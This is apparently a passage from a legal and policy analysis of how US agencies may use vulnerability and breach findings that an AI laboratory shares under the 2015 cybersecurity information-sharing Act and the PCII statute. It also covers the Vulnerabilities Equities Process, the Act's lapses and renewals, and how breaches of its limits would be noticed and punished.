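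Finding B has little offensive value, because the laboratory can correct its permissions. US intelligence agencies also need legal authority, often a court order, to target an American company. The NSA could look for the same mistake at a foreign laboratory, and doing so because of the report would probably break either statute. But professional hackers already check for loose permissions, so they would learn very little from the report.

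The laboratory probably wants the government to act on finding C. If the logs show that the weights went to a server abroad, an agency that traces the server is identifying the source of a threat. Entering the server to see who has the weights, or to delete them, could help protect the laboratory's information from spreading further. The agency would also see whatever else was on the server. The 2015 Act would not limit how the agency used that other material, because the laboratory did not provide it.

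### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

When an agency learns of a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. The U.S. government decides which to do through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The process's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

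The process works as follows:

1. An agency submits the flaw to the NSA, which runs the secretariat and notifies the other members.
2. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement among themselves, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that objects can take the matter to the National Security Council.
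4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Only government agencies, not companies, have seats on the board. Its members come from the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's representatives come from both the spying and defensive sides of the NSA, and from Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations.

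On the defensive side, the board asks how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It then considers how valuable the flaw is for spying, military operations or criminal investigations, and whether agencies could get the same result another way. It also considers the effect on relations with industry and other countries. The effect on industry should weigh against exploiting a flaw that an American company volunteered, since other companies might stop reporting.

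The board has choices besides full disclosure and silence. For example, it can restrict how agencies use a flaw, or tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

The laboratory can influence whether finding A goes through this process. The process covers only newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker knows about it. If the laboratory tells the maker before it tells CISA, the government cannot keep the flaw from the maker. An agency could still exploit the flaw until users install the patch, and the board would not review that decision. But telling the maker first would shorten the period in which the flaw is useful, which is probably worth more than a review.

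The charter exempts flaws from the normal review when agreements with private or foreign partners may restrict what the government can disclose about them. The agency keeps its own record of these flaws and reports them to the board's chair, under detailed rules in a classified annex. The FBI faced a similar obstacle in 2016, after it paid an outside party to unlock a San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. It said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

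If CISA promises a laboratory only that it will keep finding A confidential, that promise might therefore prevent the government from warning the maker and remove the flaw from review, without restricting how agencies use it. The promise should allow disclosure to the maker and separately forbid offensive use.

Finding B is outside the process because the charter excludes misconfigurations that sacrifice security for convenience or availability. No board would consider whether to tell other laboratories about the mistake. The logs in finding C are also outside the process because they are evidence of a possible theft, unless they show that the thief used an unknown flaw.

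### How often the government discloses flaws

The government publishes few figures. In fiscal year 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws through the process, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had apparently held at least 10 for some time before disclosing them. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 the makers had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

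Without knowing how many flaws agencies kept, readers can learn little from the figure of 39 about how the board usually decides. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the law requires a fuller, classified annual report to Congress's intelligence committees on the number of flaws that agencies submitted, disclosed, and excluded from review. The unclassified appendices should go back to 2018, but ODNI had released only the one for 2023 when Zero Day reported on it.

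In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed about 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. This percentage does not show how long the agency used each flaw before disclosing it, and the remaining 9 percent may include the most powerful ones. The agency used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. Hackers then published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 other attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals. A laboratory that reports a flaw has reason to worry about such theft even if it trusts the agency's motives.

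AI has made the choice between keeping and disclosing flaws more urgent. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because AI is uncovering so many flaws. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. AI may weaken the case for secrecy, because a flaw that an American agency keeps to itself may not stay secret for long if a foreign service can run a similar model on the same software. An agency also loses less by disclosing a flaw when new ones are easy to find, so the board could disclose more without giving up much.

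Because the charter is a policy, the executive branch can change it without Congress, and part of it is classified. A laboratory should ask CISA whether the 2017 version still applies. The charter also cannot expand what the 2015 Act permits, so if the Act forbids using finding A for espionage, the board cannot approve that use, however valuable the flaw is.

The same question arises for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June 2026 executive order created and the White House launched on 14 July. Its members under the order include the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). Both lead organisations that exploit flaws as well as fix them.

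Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out that the launch left open how Gold Eagle will protect the information it receives and work with existing programmes. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, advises companies to consider how such programmes will handle liability and confidentiality. Before sending a finding to Gold Eagle, a laboratory should ask whether the NSA's operational staff can see reports before a patch exists.

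### Microsoft's early warnings to intelligence agencies

The closest precedent for a company volunteering a flaw comes from June 2013, when Bloomberg, citing two people familiar with the process, reported that Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies information about bugs in its software before it released fixes. Two unnamed US officials said Microsoft and other companies knew that these warnings allowed the government to exploit software sold to foreign governments. The officials also said that Microsoft did not ask how agencies used the information, and that the agencies could not tell the company.

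Microsoft did not deny that it shared information early. A spokesman said the purpose was to give the government "an early start" on assessing and reducing risks, and named two public programmes that Microsoft ran for defensive purposes.

The two accounts are compatible. Microsoft could share a bug to help agencies protect their own computers, and an agency could then use it against someone else's. Bloomberg did not identify a case in which this happened, so its report is evidence that agencies had the opportunity and of what officials thought they could do. The report also predates the 2015 Act, so the Act's list of permitted uses did not apply. A company that shares a flaw under the Act today has a legal objection to offensive use that Microsoft lacked in 2013, but it is no better able to see what the agency does with the flaw.

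### NSA surveillance with cyber signatures

Indicators can also help an agency spy without breaking into anything. In June 2015, while Congress was considering the bill that became the Act, The New York Times and ProPublica published documents from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor. The documents showed that Justice Department lawyers had written two secret memos in 2012 that let the NSA search internet cables in the United States for signs of foreign hacking without individual warrants. The NSA could search for internet addresses and "cybersignatures", which are patterns that hackers' tools leave in network traffic.

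The Justice Department allowed searches only for addresses and signatures that the NSA could link to foreign governments. The NSA also sought permission to target hackers it could not link to a foreign power. Collecting a hacker's traffic could also capture the data the hacker was stealing, including Americans' private information.

A spokesman for ODNI defended the surveillance, saying it should surprise no one that the government gathers intelligence on foreign powers that try to penetrate American networks. Officials maintained that the programme was lawful, and the documents do not prove otherwise. The main revelations concerned how the NSA used signatures, not whether companies had volunteered them.

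The reporting still helps in judging clause (ii) of the 2015 Act. An indicator can be the kind of address or signature that the NSA searched for, and the Act permits using indicators to identify the source of a threat. If the logs in finding C contain the address of a foreign server, the NSA could plausibly use it to select traffic for collection, provided surveillance law allows this. The collected traffic might include the stolen weights. This surveillance would fall within the Act's permitted purposes, so a laboratory that objects to it needs stronger terms than the Act provides.

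### China's 2021 reporting rule

China is the best-documented example of a government that sends companies' flaw reports to its spies. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the ministry's system shares them with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a part of the Ministry of State Security linked to hacking campaigns. In 2022, Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups' growing use of unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the rule.

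This evidence is circumstantial. Cary and Del Rosso established that the intelligence service has access to the reports, and Microsoft observed that attacks increased after the rule took effect. Neither traced a particular flaw from a company's report to a break-in. Chinese hackers might also have used more unknown flaws because they had become better at finding them. China's government routinely denies that it sponsors hacking.

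The comparison with the United States is limited because reporting is mandatory for Chinese companies but voluntary for American ones, and because the 2015 Act forbids uses outside its list. But Cary and Del Rosso's method of following reports from one office to the next works for any country. The 2015 Act's distribution rules also send defensive reports to bodies with intelligence missions, so preventing offensive use in the United States depends heavily on whether officials obey the use restriction.

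The Chinese rule could also affect finding A directly. If the software's maker sells its products in China, it may have to report the flaw there within two days of hearing about it from the laboratory. Before sending the technical details, the laboratory should ask the maker whether the rule applies to it and how soon it can release a patch.

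## Relying on a law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act's limits on prosecutors, regulators and intelligence agencies cover only information that companies share while the Act is in force. Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and that term ended on 30 September 2025. Since then Congress has extended it three times, by a few months each time, and has let it lapse twice. It expires again on 11 December 2026. The PCII statute has no expiry date.

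### Two gaps and three extensions

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Original ten-year term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | Congress missed the deadline |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | First extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | The next funding law was late |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Second extension |
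| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Third extension |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) takes the dates of both lapses from CISA's guidance to companies. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, and Congress revived the Act in the law that ended the shutdown.

The second gap was closer to an accident. Coyle reported in *HR 7147 and HR 7148 Passed in House* that on 22 January the House passed a funding bill extending the Act to 30 September. The Senate changed the bill before passing it on 30 January, the day the Act was due to expire (LegisLetter, *H.R. 7148*, 2026), so the President could not sign it until 3 February.

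In September 2026 Congress extended the Act before the deadline. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the House approved an extension to 11 December in a bill to keep the government open through the midterm elections. All three extensions have been part of funding laws, so a budget dispute can end the Act's protections even if nobody involved objects to them.

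### What happens to information the government already has

The Act has a *savings clause* for information that companies shared before it expired. Under section 1510(b) of the U.S. Code, "the provisions of this subchapter shall continue in effect" for any action the Act authorised, such as a company's decision to share an indicator, and for "information obtained pursuant to an action authorized by this subchapter". In both cases, the action must have occurred before the Act ceased to have effect.

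The law firm DWT (2025) described the clause as preserving companies' protection from lawsuits, but the clause's wording on information also preserves the rules for whoever holds that information. If a laboratory shared finding A before the Act expired, agencies can still use it only for the purposes on the Act's list, and regulators cannot use it against the laboratory's lawful activities. The clause has no end date. It should also cover an agency that receives the finding from CISA after the Act expires, because the government first obtained it under the Act.

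The clause does not cover new information. Suppose the laboratory describes finding A to CISA on 9 December 2026, and on 14 December an official calls to ask which versions of the software have the flaw. If Congress has not renewed the Act, it does not protect the laboratory's answer, because the answer is a new disclosure. A laboratory that shares information shortly before an expiry date should include every necessary detail the first time.

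It should also send the finding before the Act's last day. The savings clause covers actions before "the date on which" the Act ceases to have effect, and someone could argue that this date is the last day itself, although the argument is weak because the Act is still in force that day.

When the Act lapses, companies can still share information as they did before it existed, but without its protections (Data Protection Report, 2025). They lose its protection from lawsuits, its antitrust exemption for sharing with competitors, its special exemption from freedom of information requests, and its rule that sharing does not waive legal privilege. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), stressed that they also lose the provision that lets them share despite most other laws.

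The Act's limits on the government lapse too, although public debate has mostly been about lawsuits. During a gap, the Act does not stop CISA from giving a new finding to the FTC or to the NSA's operational staff. Other laws might, but the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential business information only protects against public disclosure.

### Whether the extensions reached back over the gaps

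When Congress revives an expired law, it can restart the law from that day or treat it as though it had never expired. This choice affects any company that shared a finding while the law was expired.

The first extension, section 149 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), provides that the Act's expiry clause "shall be applied by substituting the date specified in section 106(3)" for 30 September 2025. The section 106(3) date was 30 January 2026, so the Act is effective for one continuous period from December 2015 to January 2026, which includes the gap.

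Two other sections of the same law support this reading. Under section 119, the time that this part of the law covers "shall be considered to have begun on October 1, 2025", the first day of the gap. Section 125 uses the same method to extend a charge on people convicted of certain crimes, but adds that, notwithstanding section 119, the extension "shall not apply retroactively". Congress would not have needed those words unless section 119 could make such an extension retroactive. This answers an objection a government lawyer could raise, that section 119 is about money because most of the law funds agencies. Section 149 has no restriction like the one in section 125.

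Other arguments weigh against retroactive protection. Section 124, on old Space Shuttle contracts, applies "as if it were in effect on September 30, 2025", so Congress could have been equally explicit about the 2015 Act. During the shutdown, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced a bill to make the protection from lawsuits expressly retroactive, but Congress did not pass it. Courts also presume that a new law does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly intended it to, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994).

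The second extension, which is simpler, replaced "September 30, 2025" in the Act with "September 30, 2026". The Act's text then described a single period from 2015 to September 2026, with no break for either gap. PolicyRisk's *§1510 Effective Period* (2026), which reproduces the amended section and its editorial notes, gives the new date but no separate starting date for the change.

The February law also changed the date in section 106(3) of the November law to 13 February 2026, according to the Senate's amendments in Bill Sponsor's *H.R. 7148 (engrossed-amendment)* (2026). Section 149 uses that date, so a company has a second argument that the Act covers the gap from 31 January to 3 February.

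Wiley concluded that Congress had renewed the Act retroactively from its original expiry. Other law firms were less definite. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) states that the first extension "restores legal protections", which could apply whether or not the renewal was retroactive. Fein (2025), a lawyer at Covington, noted that the first extension changed only the expiry date, and told companies that they could "now" share information under the Act's protections.

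Wiley's reading is probably right, and it is easier to defend for the limits on the government than for the protection from lawsuits. If someone had a right to sue a company over what it shared in October 2025, applying the Act retroactively would remove that right, and courts are reluctant to read a law that way without clear wording. A limit on what the FTC may do with the same information in 2027 governs only the agency's future conduct. But if an official used the information during the gap, when the Act did not forbid it, a court is unlikely to rule later that the official broke the law.

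Even on Wiley's reading, the Act protects a company only if it met the Act's conditions when it shared. A company that stopped removing personal information in October 2025 because it thought the Act no longer applied could have lost protection that the extension would otherwise have given it. A laboratory that shares anything during a future gap should therefore follow the Act's procedure as if it were still in force.

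### The same finding on four dates

Suppose the laboratory in the example sends finding B, the permission error, to CISA through the usual web form. Congress then fails to renew the Act, and in January 2027 an FTC lawyer asks CISA for its copy. The laboratory's position depends on when it sent the finding:

| Date shared | Limits on government use | Exemption from information requests | Protection from lawsuits over sharing |
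|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 October 2025 | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| 2 February 2026 | Probably | Probably | Arguable |
| 15 December 2026 | None under the Act | General exemptions only | None under the Act |

The September finding is still protected because the laboratory shared it during the law's original term, and the savings clause has kept the law's rules in force for it since. CISA cannot give it to the FTC for a case about the laboratory's lawful activities.

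The laboratory shared the October and February findings during gaps in the Act, so the Act covers them only if the extensions applied retroactively to those gaps. If they did, the savings clause will protect the findings after the Act expires in December 2026, just as it will protect the September one. If they did not, the Act never covered the findings and the savings clause does not apply to them.

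The laboratory could have reduced this doubt by sending the October finding again after 12 November. The Act would clearly cover the second copy, but the FTC could still claim that it was using the first copy and that the first was a separate disclosure outside the Act. The laboratory should also ask CISA to confirm in writing that it treats information received during the gaps as protected.

The Act does not protect the December finding when the FTC lawyer asks for it. A later renewal might protect it retroactively, and probably would if Congress again just replaced the expiry date. But in December the laboratory cannot know how Congress will word a renewal or when it will vote, and the FTC may have read the finding before the vote.

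Submitting finding B as PCII would protect it on any of the four dates if the laboratory can connect the error to critical infrastructure. The laboratory would have to send it to the PCII office first. PCII has no equivalent of the 2015 Act's immunity from lawsuits over sharing, so a laboratory with a confidentiality agreement should check whether it may share the information. Congress has extended the Act through funding laws, so a gap may coincide with a government shutdown, when the PCII office may have fewer staff to acknowledge a report. The laboratory should therefore keep proof of when the report arrived.

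A contract can also restrict government use of a finding while the 2015 Act is not in force, if the laboratory and the agency sign it before the laboratory shares the finding. The contract should list the permitted uses in full, because a promise to treat the finding "in accordance with the 2015 Act" might have no effect during a lapse. However, a contract binds only the government bodies it covers. It cannot exempt the finding from the Freedom of Information Act or stop an outsider from suing the laboratory.

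### What companies did during the gaps

Industry groups and officials expected the lapse to reduce sharing. In May 2025, 52 industry organisations urged Congress to renew the Act before it expired. A week into the first gap, Goodwin warned in *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) that the lapse could discourage information sharing. By November, federal officials, executives and other experts feared that the government might already be receiving less information about attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2025).

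Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance was calmer a year later, telling Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension, though he thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. He also said CISA was issuing fewer alerts, but blamed a shortage of staff and money.

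Daniel's account is some evidence against the predictions of a large fall, but it is inconclusive. He was describing a whole year, and the Act was out of force for less than seven weeks of it. The alliance's members had already chosen to exchange information regularly, so they were among the companies least likely to stop. A weekly count of the indicators CISA received from September to December 2025 would be much better evidence, if CISA published one.

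Law firms did not generally tell companies to stop sharing. After the second extension, DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) advised companies to review their agreements and look for other legal grounds for sharing. Fein (2026) suggested they consider whether to continue their current practices without the Act. A company with good contracts and trusted partners might reasonably have kept sharing through a six-week gap, particularly if it expected Congress to revive the Act.

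An AI laboratory may be more cautious than Daniel's members. Most routine threat information, such as the address of a server that sends malicious email, describes an attacker, so sharing it does a company little harm. But findings B and C describe the laboratory's own failures. A laboratory sharing such findings for the first time is also like the newcomers that Daniel thinks the uncertainty discouraged.

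The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity in November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, the report found that experts consider uncertainty over liability a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. It listed long-term liability protection among 16 policy options but, Bureaucracy Times noted, did not mention the December expiry.

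### The deadlock in the Senate

The Act has support in both parties and both chambers, and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration want a straightforward extension. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul says he will support a long-term renewal if Congress adopts his amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to threaten Twitter or Facebook.

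Paul's complaint is mainly about the agency CISA, which under President Biden tried to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the Biden administration denied this work restricted free speech and said it had ended the work anyway. The Trump administration has since taken credit for cracking down on it.

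Peters accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, which people often do because both are called CISA. The Act's list of permitted uses does not include policing what people post online, so renewing it would give officials no new power over speech.

Paul could answer that the agency's work ended because officials chose to end it, and that later officials could resume it unless a statute forbids it. Companies that share findings prefer a statutory limit to an official's promise for the same reason. This is a good reason to want a law, but a weaker reason to block a different law that most of Congress supports. However, being able to block a bill that others badly want gives Paul more influence than a separate bill on speech would.

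Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. One makes no other changes. The other, which dates from the 2025 shutdown, contains the retroactive protection and would rename the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. Peters said the committee had been expected to consider a renewal at a meeting in 2025, but Paul cancelled the meeting.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has a bill that would renew the Act through 2035 with some changes. The committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but by October 2026 the full House had not voted on it.

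Business groups have turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On 1 November 2026, 35 of them asked the leaders of the armed services committees to include a ten-year renewal of the law. According to Starks, their letter argued that renewal was urgent because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed". The groups wrote that defenders must therefore share information faster, and that they will do so only if they are confident about the law.

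The House passed its defence bill on 22 July with a provision extending the law for ten years. The Senate's version has no extension, and a procedural vote on that bill failed on 14 July. Negotiators could still add the extension to the final text, but Paul has objected to earlier attempts to extend the law through the defence bill.

### What a renewal would change

The dispute is about speech and how long the Act should last, not about what officials may do with the information. Peters's simpler bill would leave the use restrictions unchanged. His other bill would make the protection from lawsuits retroactive, which is not the same as making the limits on the government retroactive. A laboratory that shared a finding during a gap would want Congress to state that both are retroactive.

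Garbarino's bill could affect the use restrictions by changing the Act's definitions, even if it left the list of permitted uses alone. A broader definition of a cyber threat indicator would bring more findings under the restrictions. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Garbarino, 2025), the version offered for an earlier defence bill, begins by renumbering the definitions to make room for new ones. If the bill advances, the laboratory's lawyers should check whether the final definitions mention AI, as Daniel would like, and whether they cover attacks on models as well as on networks.

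Congress could also make the Act's limits on government use permanent and keep reviewing the provisions that encourage sharing. The Congressional Research Service points out that lawmakers may extend the Act for months, for years or indefinitely, and that a short extension gives them time to see how it works alongside newer laws, while a long one gives companies more certainty. That trade-off makes sense for the provisions that encourage sharing. There is less reason for the limits on government use to expire, because companies will probably go on sharing some information even if the Act lapses.

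The defence bill may come too late to prevent a third gap, since Congress often finishes it at the very end of the year or early the next. Another short extension in a funding law could keep the law in force until the bill passes, because the government's current funding also runs out on 11 December. The dispute may then pass to the new Congress in January. Peters is retiring, and Paul could seek the chair of a different committee.

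A laboratory that has already decided to share a finding under the Act should send it by 10 December. If it is still undecided, the deadline is a poor reason to hurry, because the government will keep whatever it receives. It can instead prepare a PCII submission or wait to see whether Congress renews the Act. The exception is a finding like A, where every week of delay leaves thousands of other organisations exposed.

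## How a breach would be noticed and punished

Even after the 2015 Act expires, its limits on use bind officials who already hold a finding. An official tempted to ignore those limits would weigh the chance of getting caught and the likely punishment, so a laboratory should weigh both before it shares anything.

### Sanctions under the 2015 Act

Section 1504(a)(3)(C) of the U.S. Code requires the government's procedures for handling indicators to include "audit capabilities", or ways to check afterwards what officials did. The procedures must also include "appropriate sanctions" for federal officers, employees and agents who "knowingly and willfully" do something unauthorised under the Act.

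Congress defined neither phrase. It created no new crime and set no minimum penalty, so agencies largely decide for themselves what is appropriate. The privacy guidelines that the Justice and Homeland Security departments wrote under the Act mention the usual penalties for misusing government computers, which range from remedial training to loss of a security clearance or dismissal.

The words "knowingly and willfully" protect officials who make honest mistakes, but they also protect officials who follow bad legal advice. Suppose an NSA lawyer concludes that the Act's exception for intelligence activities lets the agency use finding A, the unpatched flaw, against a foreign ministry. An analyst who relies on that advice probably breaks the Act, but not willfully. The agency that benefited from the operation would also decide on any punishment.

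### Prison for disclosing PCII

The PCII statute has a harsher penalty. Under section 673(f) of the U.S. Code, a federal officer or employee who "knowingly publishes, divulges, discloses, or makes known" protected information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and also loses their job.

All four verbs in section 673(f) describe telling somebody. Suppose CISA lawfully gives a PCII report on finding A to an authorised analyst at the NSA, who then uses the flaw to enter the ministry's network. The analyst has probably violated section 673(a)(1)(D), which limits use as well as disclosure. But section 673(f) probably does not apply if the analyst told nobody outside the authorised group.

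A prosecutor could argue that the analyst made the flaw known to the colleagues who wrote the attack code. That argument fails if they were also authorised to read the report. Courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Congress mentioned use in one part of section 673 but not in the penalty.

There seems to be no public record of a prosecution under section 673(f) since Congress passed it in 2002. Officials may have kept what companies shared secret, but it is also hard to trace a leaked report to one reader, and prosecutors may prefer laws with longer sentences. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works.

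The PCII rules give a company some chance of hearing about a leak. Anyone with access must report a suspected unauthorised disclosure, and if the program's manager or a security officer confirms it, the manager must notify the company that submitted the information. The manager can withhold notice if it might harm an investigation or national security, an exception that would probably cover an intelligence operation. The duty to notify covers only lost or disclosed information, so it would not apply if an analyst secretly misused a report.

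### What a company could do in court

The 2015 Act gives companies no right to sue the government for misusing what they shared.

In April 2015 the House of Representatives passed two information-sharing bills that would have let injured people recover damages from the government. The National Cybersecurity Protection Advancement Act covered injuries from an agency's intentional or wilful violation of the bill's limits on use. The Protecting Cyber Networks Act contained a similar remedy for violations of its privacy guidelines. An injured person could have recovered actual damages or $1,000, whichever was greater, plus legal fees. The House had approved a comparable remedy in an earlier bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, but Congress left all of these provisions out of the final 2015 law.

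The House remedies would have given an injured person two years from the violation to sue, so they would have helped only with breaches discovered within that time. If a company's report had led to an operation as long as the NSA's use of the Windows flaw, the company could have lost its right to sue before it learned of the violation.

The PCII statute rules out a lawsuit more directly. Under section 674 of the U.S. Code, nothing in that part of the law creates "a private right of action", so a laboratory cannot sue under the statute even if an agency plainly violated it.

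Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can ask a federal court to stop an unlawful agency decision, but it cannot recover damages. It would have to identify the decision and show that it suffered harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. A laboratory that only suspected misuse of its finding would probably fail for the same reason.

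The company's other option is to claim that the government took its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for using or disclosing trade secrets that a company had submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality. Such a claim might help with finding B, the permission error, if the report on it contained trade secrets. It would help much less with finding A, because the flaw is in another company's software.

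The limits on use help a laboratory more when it is defending itself. If the FTC brought a case based on an indicator, the laboratory could ask the court to reject it under the 2015 Act's ban on regulatory use. It could also object if someone used a PCII report as evidence in a civil case.

Criminal defendants have less protection. Neither statute requires courts to exclude evidence that prosecutors used in violation of its limits, and courts seldom exclude evidence over a statutory violation unless Congress has told them to. So even if the employee in finding C (the suspicious logs) showed that prosecutors misused an indicator, the court might still admit the evidence at trial.

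### Five reports from the inspectors general

Since companies can rarely enforce the limits, oversight depends largely on inspectors general, who audit agencies from within. Each of the seven bodies that receive indicators has one. Section 1506 of the U.S. Code requires these inspectors to submit a joint report to Congress every two years. They must review whether agencies used indicators appropriately, count the indicators that arrived through the Homeland Security system, and include the Attorney General's count of prosecutions that used shared information. The public can read the unclassified parts of the report.

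The inspectors have published five editions, all compiled by the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. They are the *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2017), the *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2019), a 2021 edition with the same title as the 2019 one, a 2023 edition, and the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

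| Edition | Main period covered | Indicators Homeland Security received through its automated system | Justice Department's answer on prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2016 | 181,307 from non-federal organisations, November 2016 to June 2017 | Not measurable |
| 2019 | 2017–2018 | Over 900,000, then over 4 million | Not measurable |
| 2021 | 2019–2020 | 4,584,463, then 12,041,366 | Not tracked |
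| 2023 | 2021–2022 | 9,888,099, then 809,844 | Not tracked; senior prosecutors generally remembered none |
| 2025 | 2023–2024 | 1,052,596, then 10,281,582 | Not tracked; senior prosecutors generally remembered none |

No edition reported an improper use. The figures for 2023 and 2024 also include defensive measures.

Congress asked for a count of how often the government used information shared under the Act to prosecute, but never got one. The Justice Department explained that evidence in a case may come from many sources, so it could not credit a case solely to shared information. That is a reasonable objection to claiming that an indicator caused a conviction, but the count requires only a record of when shared information was used, which the department could keep even when it had other evidence. The 2021, 2023 and 2025 editions made no recommendations, so none of them called for the department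 to start counting.

The inspectors reported that the prosecutors could not recall shared information serving as evidence, which is some reason to think indicators rarely reach court. But shared information could still help investigators find other evidence. The logs in finding C, for example, could lead the FBI to a suspect's home computer, and prosecutors might then show the jury only what was on the computer.

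The volumes are weak evidence of how much companies trust the system. The total fell by more than 90 percent between 2021 and 2022, then grew almost tenfold between 2023 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that the automated system mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. The number of organisations using it fell by 65 percent from its peak in 2020, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025). An emailed report on finding A might not appear in the totals.

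### How the inspectors judged proper use

For the 2017 edition, the inspectors sent agencies a questionnaire and compiled the answers. Nine of the ten organisations that answered said they had used and distributed indicators appropriately. The Commerce Department considered any use appropriate if it improved "situational awareness", a standard that simply reading a report would almost always meet. The tenth, the NSA, said it had not used or distributed any indicators from other agencies.

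The NSA was also the only organisation to limit its answers to the Homeland Security system, because it believed that the Act covered only sharing through that system. The others answered for every channel. The NSA's answers would therefore not have covered a finding that a company emailed directly to the agency.

The later editions had a clearer test, under which a use is appropriate if it is meant to mitigate a threat. Espionage against a foreign ministry would normally fail this test, so an auditor who found it should have reported it. The test is stricter than the Act, which also allows the information to be used in some prosecutions.

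The test for distributing information is much weaker. In the 2019 edition, a recipient needed the right security clearance and a "need to know", and the information could not contain personal details. The later editions dropped the need-to-know requirement. Under the later test, an official could give finding A to an NSA hacker with the right clearance, and the auditors could call this appropriate.

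The auditors also had little to examine at the military and intelligence agencies. In the 2019 edition, the NSA again answered only for the automated system. It said it had not used the system's information in 2017 or 2018 because it had not managed to load it into its "mission repositories" until March 2019. The statement therefore covers only the period before the agency's analysts could search the information there. Loading the information does not show misuse, and the NSA's missions include defence.

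Some parts of the Defense Department kept no records of the indicators they received, so the auditors tested other information, whatever its source. For the 2021 edition, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the auditors no samples of what they had shared or received. One result for a third agency was classified. By the 2023 edition, defence officials said the volume was too high to track what other agencies had sent them.

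The 2025 edition rates the Defense Department's use of indicators as appropriate. Its published explanation is a single sentence stating that several parts of the department used and distributed indicators from other federal agencies. The inspectors relied largely on interviews, and they tested examples "as needed".

To assess the Act's audit and sanction requirements, the auditors mainly checked, in 2019 and 2021, whether agencies that wrote their own procedures had covered both subjects. An agency could have good written procedures for audits and still never check who opened finding A. Five defence components had inadequate procedures in 2019 and four did in 2021, mostly because of gaps in the rules on personal information and on correcting errors. MeriTalk reported that a separate review by the Defense Department's inspector general in November 2018 had found that the NSA, Cyber Command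 and two other components had not fully implemented the Act.

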